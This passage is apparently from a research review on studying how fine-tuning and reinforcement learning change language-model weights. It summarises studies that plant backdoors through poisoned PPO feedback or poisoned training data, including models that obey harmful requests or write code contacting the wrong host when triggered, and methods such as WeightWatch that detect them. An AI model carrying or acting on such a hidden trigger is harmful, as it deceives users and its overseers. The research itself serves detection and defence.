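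Size may be a worse guide after reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues followed two models through PPO training and found that the share of changed weights kept growing while accuracy went up and down.

Running the model can help here too. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) describes an earlier method, Delta Activations, that embeds a fine-tuned model by how its internal activity on a few generic prompts differs from the base model's. These embeddings grouped models by subject, while flattened weights grouped them poorly.

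### Putting a weight change into words

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained language models to describe their own changes. They used ordinary fine-tuning to make 4,760 adapters, each of which gave the model a favourite topic that appeared only after a secret code. They then trained one further adapter on 4,660 of these. Adding it to a changed model was meant to let the model name the topic it had been trained on when asked, without seeing the code.

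On the 100 remaining adapters, the answers for Qwen3-4B scored an average of 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for asking the changed model directly. The method also worked on kinds of trigger that were not in its training data. But a version trained to recover the secret codes got none of 100 right, and an adapter trained to name topics scored only 1.25 at summarising news that a model had learned. That adapter had learned to report one kind of change, much as a backdoor detector may recognise only the kind of backdoor in its training set.

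### Looking for backdoors in weight changes

Zhong and Raghunathan tested models trained by reinforcement learning. Their method, WeightWatch, needs only the base model and one fine-tuned version. It looks at how fine-tuning changed two weight matrices in each layer and takes the 20 strongest output directions of each change. It then measures how closely the model's activity aligns with each direction as the model processes text, and flags an input if any alignment is outside the range seen so far.

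The false alarm rate falls as more ordinary inputs extend the range. If n ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new maximum in a given direction is 1/n, and the same holds for the minimum. With t directions, the rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1 per cent after 256,000 inputs.

Five of the test models had learned a backdoor through PPO with poisoned feedback, and obeyed harmful requests when a trigger was present. WeightWatch flagged 99.8 per cent of the triggered conversations and 0.7 per cent of ordinary ones. It did about as well on most of the models with backdoors from ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that a weight change from reinforcement learning can contain a detectable trace of learned behaviour. However, the method detects a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger,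 so it can't show in advance that a model has none.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested this on Gemma 3 270M, which has 270 million weights. A script compares parts of the weight change from fine-tuning with every token in the vocabulary, then lists on a single page the tokens that the change affects most. A large language model reads the page and a short statement of the fine-tuning's purpose. The backdoors, planted by ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data, made Gemma write code that contacted the wrong web host.

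The reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and correctly described the backdoor's effect in all 40. It found none of the 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters. When the page instead listed how the model's outputs had changed on six example tasks, the reader flagged 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters. In a small trial on a model with a billion weights, the original page revealed all nine backdoors, with no false alarms among 27 clean models. A billion weights is still small for a language model, and the TrojAI evaluators found weight analysis much weaker on large networks.

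### The cost of a population trained by reinforcement learning

Large maps of adapters already exist outside language modeling. *Adapters as Data* (2026) samples from a collection of about 65,000 adapters for one image generator, each trained to reproduce a different synthetic face. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that even rank-1 adapters can match full training in reinforcement learning, so a similar collection for reinforcement learning would be easy to store.

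Training the models would take the most computation, because in reinforcement learning a model has to write new answers throughout the run, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses existing ones. Miahi and Belilovsky trained each of their models for 400 steps, with a group of answers to every problem, so a thousand such runs would take 400,000 steps. In the most useful population, every adapter would start from the same random numbers and train for the same length, and only what the reward favours would vary, so that a reader could rely less on how far training had gone.
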